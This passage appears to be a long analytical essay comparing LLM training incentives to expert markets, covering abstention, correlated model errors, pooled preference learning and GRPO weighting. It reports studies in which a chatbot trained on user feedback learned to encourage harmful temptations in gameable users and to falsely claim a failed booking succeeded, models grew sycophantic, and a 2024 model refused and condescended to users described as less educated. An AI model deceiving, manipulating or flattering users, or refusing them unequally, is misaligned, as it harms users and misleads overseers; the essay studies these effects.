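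| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at q = 60% | Expected score at q = 80% | GPT-5-mini, per 100 questions | o4-mini, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| **0.5** | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| **0.75** | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −46.4 | −209.8 |
| **0.9** | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | −171.2 | −670.6 |

GPT-5-mini declined 63 percent of the questions and got 21 percent wrong, while o4-mini declined hardly any and got 77 percent wrong. o4-mini still had the higher accuracy, but a penalty of a tenth of a point per wrong answer would reverse the order. The instructions in these runs didn't mention a penalty. When they told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8 percent against 20.2.

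The usual grading is like paying an expert for every cure and charging her nothing for failures. If her treatments cost her nothing, she will never turn anyone away. A penalty for wrong answers works like liability for damages. But the value of a right to refuse depends on the payoffs. An expert who could refuse at the uniform price of 40 would turn away every major case, although each is worth curing. Likewise, a model with a confidence threshold of 0.9 will withhold answers that have a 50 to 90 percent chance of being right. A user who loses no more from a wrong answer than he gains from a right one would have wanted those answers.

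OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because models can abstain. The evidence on whether they abstain at the right times is mixed. Kalai and colleagues stated the rule to four leading models of late 2025, and all four declined more often as the threshold rose. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

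Smaller models hardly react to the stakes. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave the rule to twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20 percent of questions. Adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models declined slightly less often at the higher threshold.

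Applying a threshold from outside the model did better on some questions. Moon had each model estimate how likely its own answer was to be true, corrected the estimates against known results, and kept only answers above the threshold. This kept 46 percent of answers at a threshold of 0.5 and 4 percent at 0.9, as expected if the estimates are sound. But when the corrections were learned on one set of trivia questions and applied to another, the method could score worse than declining every question.

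### Asking another model

A developer or user who doubts an answer can also get a second opinion by sampling another answer or asking a different model. In this setting, d includes both the cost of getting the second answer and the cost of finding out which answer is right when the two differ. The first cost may be only a fraction of a cent, but because of the second, d isn't necessarily close to zero.

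Customers of liable experts avoid the second part because they can buy the cheaper treatment and still be sure of a cure. A user with two conflicting answers about his slow database has no such guarantee. If one answer tells him to add an index, he can try it and time the report in minutes, but if both tell him to rebuild the database in different ways, he may need an engineer for a week.

Agreement between answers is easy to notice, so many systems use it to check their output. Kalai and colleagues had each of their four models answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers were consistent, and the system declined to answer if they weren't. The shares of right and wrong answers below follow from the scores Kalai and colleagues report for questions with no stated penalty.

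| | Right, one answer | Right, after the check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| **GPT-5** | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| **Grok 4** | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

About a third of the wrong answers survived for three of the models, compared with two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5, perhaps because it had already declined a third of the questions and made its remaining errors consistently.

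Asking a different model helps less than it would if models made mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, mostly with ten options and answered by 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

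Random picking is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options tempt both models and people more than others. Some shared "errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key, where good models would agree because they are right. Even so, someone who treats agreement as a sign of truth can still be misled when the tempting answer is wrong.

Agreement between two models is a less reliable check when they share errors. Suppose each model is right on 80 percent of four-option questions. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 65 percent of questions, and only 2 percent of the agreed answers would be wrong. If instead the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first one misses, and they pick the same wrong option on 60 percent of the questions they both miss, they agree on 76 percent of questions, and 8 percent of the agreed answers are wrong.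 The user has fewer disagreements to resolve, 24 in 100 instead of 35, so second opinions seem to take less work even though they are less informative. Shared errors also make a second opinion worthless in the market where every expert lies about every minor problem, though the models here needn't be lying.

Using a model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. Judges also underrate more accurate models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested nine judges and found that all favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of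 those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51 percent to 41.

Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models improve. If that continues, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that no other model catches, and the checking included in d will have to come from people or from tests that don't depend on a model's opinion, such as running the code.

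### Trying a cheap model first

Some systems, called cascades, send every question to a cheap model first and pass on only those it seems unable to handle. This resembles the specialization equilibrium, in which every customer first visits an expert who does only minor treatments, and those with major problems move on.

Suppose the cheap model costs 1 per question, the strong one costs 20, and one question in four is hard. A cascade that tries the cheap model first and passes only the hard questions to the strong one costs an average of 1 + ¼ × 20 = 6 per question, compared with 20 for using the strong model every time. As in the market, the waste is the first attempt at the hard cases, which averages ¼ per question.

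The cascade resembles the market only in how it sorts cases. In the market model, the cheap expert would lose money by keeping a major case and, by assumption, never misdiagnoses one. There is no penalty when a cheap language model keeps a question it can't answer, unless someone builds one in. If it wrongly keeps 30 percent of the hard questions, the cost falls from 6 to 4.5, so a developer who tracks only cost will think the cascade has improved, even though 7.5 percent of all users get a bad answer.

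If a wrong answer does 100 of damage and the strong model always gets the question right for 20, the threshold rule says the cheap model should keep a question only when its chance of being right is above 80 percent. Sorting questions this way requires a good estimate of that chance and a decision that follows it. Moon's small models, the natural candidates for the cheap role, mostly failed to adjust their decisions to a stated threshold, so the developer would have to apply the threshold outside the model and recheck it whenever the questions change.

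Specialization arises because customers are free to leave, and it slightly raises their average cost. A developer, by contrast, adopts a cascade to save money and can drop it if it doesn't.

### Whether rejection rewards honesty

An outside option lets evaluators punish bad answers, but only the ones they notice. Suppose a model's best guess is right 30 percent of the time and evaluators spot 40 percent of wrong answers. They reject the guess 28 percent of the time and accept it 72 percent of the time. Admitting ignorance is then the better strategy for the model only if evaluators accept the admission more than 72 percent of the time. If they spotted 90 percent of wrong answers, they would accept the guess only 37 percent of the time, and admitting ignorance would be much more likely to be the better strategy.

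Rating instructions can make this worse. *HelpSteer3-Preference* tells annotators to choose "Neither response is valid" if neither answer follows the instructions or is correct. Annotators could use this option to reject two answers that frankly admit ignorance, but they won't use it to reject a fluent wrong answer if they don't recognize the error. Training on such labels would teach a model to avoid looking wrong.

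Refusals in Fong's model keep the seller honest without this problem, because customers turn down a fixed share of major recommendations without trying to recognize false ones. The equivalent in training would be to routinely lower the scores of the kind of answer a bluffer prefers, such as a confident, unchecked claim. This would penalize true claims too, just as customers in Fong's model refuse some honest recommendations.

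Rewarding the model for declining can also produce behavior that only looks honest. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decline when its estimated chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, which hadn't appeared in training, the model answered only 1 percent of questions, but it answered more than 90 percent when the prompt also asked it to keep its reply to a few words.

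## Raters and prompts that differ

Developers pool the judgments of many raters, and a standard reward model gives each answer one score regardless of who rated it or who will read it, which is another form of the homogeneity assumption. In the market, the effect of differences between customers depended on whether the expert could see them. In training, the reward model has no information about some differences between raters, while other differences show in what a user types, so the language model can react to them. Prompts also differ, but the same set of rewards has to work for all of them.

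### A majority that barely cares

Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of value, and the other 30 percent prefer B by 4 units. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these values into votes.

| | Value of A minus value of B | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority (70%)** | +1 | 73.1% |
| **Minority (30%)** | −4 | 1.8% |
| **All raters** | −0.5 | 51.7% |

A wins the vote even though B is worth more on average. A reward model fitted to these votes scores A about 0.07 above B, and more votes would only make that estimate more precise.

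The minority loses because the probability of choosing B levels off as the preference for it grows. A rater who prefers B by 4 already picks it 98 percent of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change his votes. Even if the minority preferred B by 400, A would still win 51.2 percent of the votes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) discuss almost the same example in *The Sign Estimator*. They show that, under some assumptions about the data, pooled training in effect weights raters by the variance of their choices, so raters who are nearly undecided count for more than raters who are sure. In the example, this variance is 0.197 for a majority rater and 0.018 for a minority rater.

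Their remedy changes the training loss so that it counts only whether the model predicts each vote correctly. This recovers the right order of average values if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that raters are as likely to be a given distance above the average as below it. In simulations with personas based on real people, the method cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 percent. It wouldn't help with A and B, where 70 percent of raters are 1.5 above the average and 30 percent are 3.5 below it, because the majority would still decide the order.

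The example also assumes that a unit of value means the same for everyone. The formula estimates how much a rater cares from how consistently he chooses, so a careful rater with a mild preference looks like a careless one with a strong preference. The theoretical results below share this assumption.

### Pooled votes as an election

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. If raters compare all pairs equally often, an answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the other answers.

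With two answers, this is a majority vote, but with three, an answer can lose even though a majority prefers it to each of the others. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank the answers A, B, C, 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and everyone votes for the answer they prefer.

| | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **B** | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
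| **C** | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to C. Without C in the data, A would get the highest reward. A may also be worth the most on average, for example if the majority values it at 10 and nobody values B or C at more than 3. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled training can rank answers in the wrong order even when the majority picks the more valuable answer in every pair.

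A Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. If A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 percent and C's rises to 50, so A wins with 60 percent. Raters have this incentive only if they care about the finished model's output and can guess how others will vote. It is stronger for users who give feedback than for paid raters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the incentive, with random dictatorship as the main example. Under that rule, the developer picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences, so nobody gains by lying.

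Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling still ranks answers by average value if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and a mild further condition holds. Pooling can mislead when an answer matters a great deal to a few people. The researchers imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

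Giving more weight to strong feelings is risky because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous. The developer usually can't do this anyway. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons, however many it is given.

A developer can find out where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They used Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25 percent of a set of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving. When the researchers used the low end of the predicted range, their best model did so for 13 percent. Its accuracy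 in judging helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

### How much value pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put bounds on the loss. They place every rater's values between 0 and 1 and assume that he prefers x to y with probability

1 / [1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))],

where β now measures how reliably votes follow values. An alignment method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

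D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

RLHF without a penalty for departing from the earlier model has a distortion of at most D².

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| **4** | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| **10** | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

On this scale, the example with A and B has β = 4. The majority values A at 0.25, the minority values B at 1, and each group values the other answer at zero. A is worth 0.175 on average and B is worth 0.3, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.71.

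The lower limit comes from populations whose votes give no information about which answer is best. Let β be 4 again, and suppose that 9.4 percent of raters value one special answer at 1 and all other answers at 0. The remaining raters value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.05. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel, so the votes on every pair split evenly. The special answer is worth 0.094 on average and the others 0.045, but it can't be identified from the data. If each rater made several comparisons, a more elaborate method might find the minority from correlations between votes.

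Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. The method looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head votes, rather than scoring answers. With only two answers, it still picks the majority's choice, A.

RLHF can do much worse than D² when the model has to stay close to its earlier behavior. The proof uses a case where raters mostly compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, that the model almost never writes. The rewards for a and b therefore depend mainly on how each compares with c. A tiny minority that loves b can raise its reward above a's, even though a is worth far more on average. Since training can't make c common, the model ends up favoring b, and the loss grows exponentially with β.

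Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace this exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the model writes. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. Without the mismatch, RLHF with capped rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. Developers should be close to that case, at least when training starts, if their own model writes the answers that raters compare, but they may not be if they reuse public comparisons of other models' answers.

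### Training for groups and individuals

If the model could recognize the two kinds of rater in the example, it could give A to the majority and B to the minority. The average value would be 0.475, compared with 0.3 for the better single answer.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for doing this with groups that may overlap. The method learns from one comparison per person and gives every group the distortion bound that Nash learning guarantees only for the whole population. The developer has to name the groups in advance and observe who belongs to them during and after training. Adding groups requires little extra data, but for the same accuracy, a group with 2 percent of the raters requires ten times as many raters in total as a group with 20 percent.

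They tested the method on two sets of ratings. In one, 3,369 people rated four coffees. In the other, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" They measured the distortion for the worst-served group. A distortion of 1.08 means that the best single mix of options for that group would be worth 8 percent more to it than what it got.

| | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
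|---|---|---|
| **Training by group** | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| **Nash learning for everyone** | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| **The group method with one group** | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| **Equal mix, no training** | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, training on everyone's votes served the worst-off group less well than no training did. It raised the population's average by favoring options that some groups disliked. The equal mix did badly on the sky question partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

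The benefit looks much smaller when real people talk to personalized chatbots. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had rated models' answers two years earlier. They used the old ratings to train one model on everyone's preferences and another that also learned a short code for each person. They asked each participant to talk to both models, to the original model without this training (Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) and to a Llama model whose prompt described the participant. Participants didn't know which model was which.

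| | Favorite after the first reply | Rating out of 100, relative to the original | Weekly price, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained for the individual** | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| **Trained on pooled ratings** | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| **Original model** | 22.0% | – | – |
| **Description in the prompt** | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training accounted for about three quarters of the gain in ratings. One reason may be that different people ask different kinds of questions, so a model can learn what suits a kind of question without knowing who asked it. An average over ordinary conversations is also weak evidence about cases like the Pell Grant, where a few people have a lot at stake. The individual code took up the equivalent of 10 tokens of the model's input, while the written descriptions took up 175 or 581 and did worse, largely because they led to shorter replies.

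Reward models are still weak at judging what suits a particular person. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 pairs of good answers in which only one addressed what the user had said he cared about. The highest score was 76 percent, by Gemini 3 Flash in one of three subject areas. But most of the models tested, including that one, saw no information about the user, so the score mainly measures how well general taste predicts personal taste. Reward models trained for personalization did no better, at 49 to 68 percent, though they had little to learn from because the data contained only one question per user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), the scores of trained reward models correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalized answers. Even trained annotators agreed only moderately, which limits how well any single judge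 could do.

Other methods trade accuracy against computing time and memory. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a personalized reward model that writes an evaluation before giving a score, which makes it slower than a model that outputs a number directly. *MoPLEx* (2026) models ratings as coming from a mixture of several clusters of raters and reports cutting running time and memory by up to a factor of three with comparable performance.

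### When the model can recognize its user

In all the methods above, developers use differences between people to serve them better. But a language model that can recognize susceptible users may also learn to exploit them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, using a version of the KTO method. In one setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or violence. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these temptations, while the others rewarded good advice.

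The chatbot learned to encourage the gameable users and behave properly with everyone else, even when only 2 percent of users were gameable. Suppose a reply scores 1 if the user likes it and −1 otherwise. Giving everyone good advice then scores 0.96 on average, giving everyone harmful encouragement scores −0.96, and matching the reply to the user scores 1. Targeting scores highest however small the gameable group is. If the chatbot couldn't tell users apart, harmful encouragement would outscore good advice only if more than half of them were gameable.

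The cue has to be reliable, though. Suppose 2 percent of users are gameable, and the cue marks 90 percent of them but also 5 percent of the others. Among 1,000 users, it then marks 18 who are gameable and 49 who aren't, and encouraging all 67 would lose reward. Targeting increases reward only if the cue marks fewer than about 1.8 percent of the others. In the experiment, a second language model wrote user backgrounds that implied either gullibility or independence, so the cue was probably much clearer than a single real conversation would provide. A chatbot that remembers months of conversations could have better cues.

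Safeguards helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and failed, but users couldn't see the error, and the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. This is close to overcharging, and the chatbot didn't need to target particular users because none of them could see the failure. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of traveling.

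Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues note an exception for raters who chat with the model themselves, since their messages reveal something about them.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found a different kind of unequal treatment in three finished models, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3. They put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 817 on common misconceptions and 1,000 on science. All three models were significantly less accurate on the misconception questions when the biography described the user as less educated or as a non-native English speaker than when there was no biography. Differences on the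 science questions were smaller and not always significant.

Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11 percent of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6 percent when questions came without a biography. The other two models rarely refused anyone. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44 percent of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1 percent for highly educated users. The biographies were partly caricatures, and newer models have replaced all three, so these rates describe 2024 systems.

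Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a subject may have rewarded answers that confirmed their mistakes, or that the models may have absorbed prejudices from their training text. They didn't test either explanation. Their study shows that the models served some users worse than others, but not that anything rewarded the models for this, whereas the cheating experts in earlier sections gained from serving customers unequally.

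| | Who gets worse treatment | What the seller or model gains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fong's expert** | customers who value a cure highly | profit on a false bill | theory |
| **Athens taxi drivers** | passengers who don't know the city or the fare rules | a higher fare | field experiment |
| **Williams and colleagues** | users who reward encouragement | simulated approval | training experiment |
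| **Poole-Dayan and colleagues** | users described as less educated or non-native speakers | nothing that the study measured | test of finished models |

The trained chatbot resembles the taxi drivers more than Fong's expert, because gameable users don't expect to be targeted and reward the chatbot for responses that harm them. Fong's customers know that they are targets and refuse the expert's recommendations often enough to limit the fraud.

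Newer evidence from real people is relevant to this incentive, though not to targeting. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, training on ratings made the models more sycophantic (more likely to flatter users and avoid disagreeing with them) by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. With length and other traits held equal, each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, so sycophancy may account for about one point of the trained models' advantage. These figures are correlations, and another language model scored the sycophancy, but they suggest that ordinary people also reward some of what Williams and colleagues' simulated users rewarded.

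### One reward schedule for different prompts

Prompts differ in difficulty, in how likely they are to need a long or expensive answer, and in how easily someone can check the result. Suppose half of all prompts are simple lookups and half are requests to fix faulty software. A long answer solves every problem, while a short one solves only minor ones. A solution is worth 10 to the user, and the extra reading a long answer requires reduces the user's benefit by 4. If the chance of a major problem is h, a long answer is worth 10h − 4 more than a short one.

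| | Chance of a major problem | Extra value of a long answer | Extra reward under one schedule | Long answers under one schedule | Long answers with separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lookups** | 10% | −3 | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| **Software faults** | 70% | +3 | 0 | 50% | 95% |
| **Average** | 40% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

A developer who applies one length penalty to everything would set it so that long and short answers earn the same reward, which is exactly right on average. But that reward doesn't favor short answers to lookups or long ones to software faults. The last two columns assume that the model started with an even mix of long and short answers and that the weight on the penalty for departing from earlier behavior is 1. Separate rewards would be worth 1.36 more per prompt, even though the average answer length would be the same.

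A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can in principle learn separate rewards for kinds that look different. The problem remains when the same words could describe either kind, as with the report that takes ten minutes to load, or when the developer adds a fixed penalty on length after fitting the reward model.

Differences in how answers are checked have a similar effect. Suppose a program checks mathematics answers and never rewards a wrong one, while a rater checks history answers and misses 60 percent of errors, giving each missed error a reward of 1. In an equal mix of the two subjects, a wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.3. If "I don't know" also gets 0.3, it does as well as bluffing on average. But a model without a good answer still learns to say "I don't know" in mathematics, where bluffing gets 0, and to bluff in history, where bluffing gets 0.6 on average.

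### Difficulty and the weight of each prompt

Models that learn to reason often train on problems with checkable answers. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt and a program gives each one a reward, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer's "advantage" is

(reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

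Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Subtracting the average removes a constant for each prompt, which is harmless for the same reason that the missing constant in reward models is. But dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposes a correction, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division.

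| Right answers out of 8 | Right answer, GRPO | Wrong answer, GRPO | Right answer, Dr. GRPO | Wrong answer, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| **4** | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| **7** | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 | −0.88 |

The division triples the advantages when one or seven of the eight answers are right, but only doubles them when four are. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the result as larger advantages for very easy and very hard prompts than for evenly split ones. That is true of the rare answer in a group, such as the one success on a hard prompt. But adding up the sizes of all eight advantages shows that the evenly split prompt still has the most influence under GRPO, with a total of 8 compared with 5.3 for a prompt with one or seven right answers. Without the division, the totals are 4 and 1.75, which is a proportionally wider gap.

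According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), Dr. GRPO raises the average success rate p when groups are large, while GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p. Suppose an update could raise the success rate either from 98 to 99 percent on an easy prompt or from 50 to 52 percent on a medium one. The medium prompt's gain counts for twice as much under Dr. GRPO, but the easy prompt's gain counts for more under GRPO, at 0.083 compared with 0.040. If a model could learn to solve every prompt, both methods would lead to the same result. The choice matters when improving on one kind of prompt means doing less well on another.

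The division is therefore a choice about whose prompts count, and it isn't obviously a mistake. A developer who wants a few more users to get their first correct answer to a very hard question might prefer GRPO's weights. But the same formula gives as much weight to removing the last errors on very easy questions, and few developers would deliberately choose both.

GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 100 tokens, which favors longer wrong answers. Dr. GRPO removes this division too.

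The correction leaves a larger imbalance in place, because hard prompts produce usable updates less often than easy ones. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. When the chance of success is 5 percent, all eight answers fail about two times in three. In the experiments of *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), hard prompts produced a usable update on an average of 2.14 steps per training run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. This difference in frequency mattered much more than the difference in scaling, since dividing by the standard deviation scaled up updates from hard prompts only 17 percent more than those from easy prompts.

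Success rates in the remaining groups also misrepresent a prompt's difficulty. If the model solves a prompt 5 percent of the time, its average success rate is about 15 percent in the groups that contain both right and wrong answers. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the resulting bias in the advantages but doesn't remove it.

### Whether separate rewards invite discrimination

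Separate rewards would fix many of these errors, but in the market, more freedom to treat customers differently hurt some customers. A single expert who could post several tariffs sold honest advice to low-risk customers and overtreated the rest. Williams and colleagues warn of a similar danger in training, where the targeting they found would get worse if developers trained a separate model for each user.

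But a single reward scheme for everyone doesn't prevent targeting. Their chatbot learned from the pooled feedback of all its users, and it still singled out the 2 percent who could be gamed because it had access to their backgrounds. People are protected when the model has no information about who they are, but a chatbot with a memory already has much of that information. A developer who refuses to train by group may therefore lose the benefits of doing so without preventing targeting.

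Guarantees for each group do not solve the problem either. Brodkey and colleagues' method ensures that no group does much worse than the distortion bound allows, as long as people's choices reflect what is good for them. This protects a minority from neglect, but if gameable users form a group and vote for encouragement, the method will give it to them even when it is flattery.

Whether the model can gain from mislabeling a prompt depends on who labels it. In the example with lookups and software faults, long answers should earn 3 more than short ones on faults and 3 less on lookups. The model can't gain from a false label if the developer labels prompts before the model sees them. But if the model makes the diagnosis itself, it can present a lookup as a fault and collect the reward for a long answer. An expert has the same incentive when there are two prices and customers can't observe which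 treatment they receive, and the market needed verifiable treatments or a uniform price to remove it.

The case for separate rewards is strongest where groups need different things and someone can check the result, as with financial aid for low-income students, and weakest where people differ mainly in how they like to be addressed. Individual training added only about 1.5 points out of 100 in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, and ratings of style also reward flattery. The participants rated the acceptability of personalization methods that use stated preferences or ratings at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer things about them from their chats or personal characteristics.

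Developers who do train by group can test for unequal service by asking the same factual question under different user profiles, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did. The answers should be equally accurate for every profile, though their tone may vary. Average scores can't replace this test, since Williams and colleagues' chatbot scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity when 2 percent of users were gameable.
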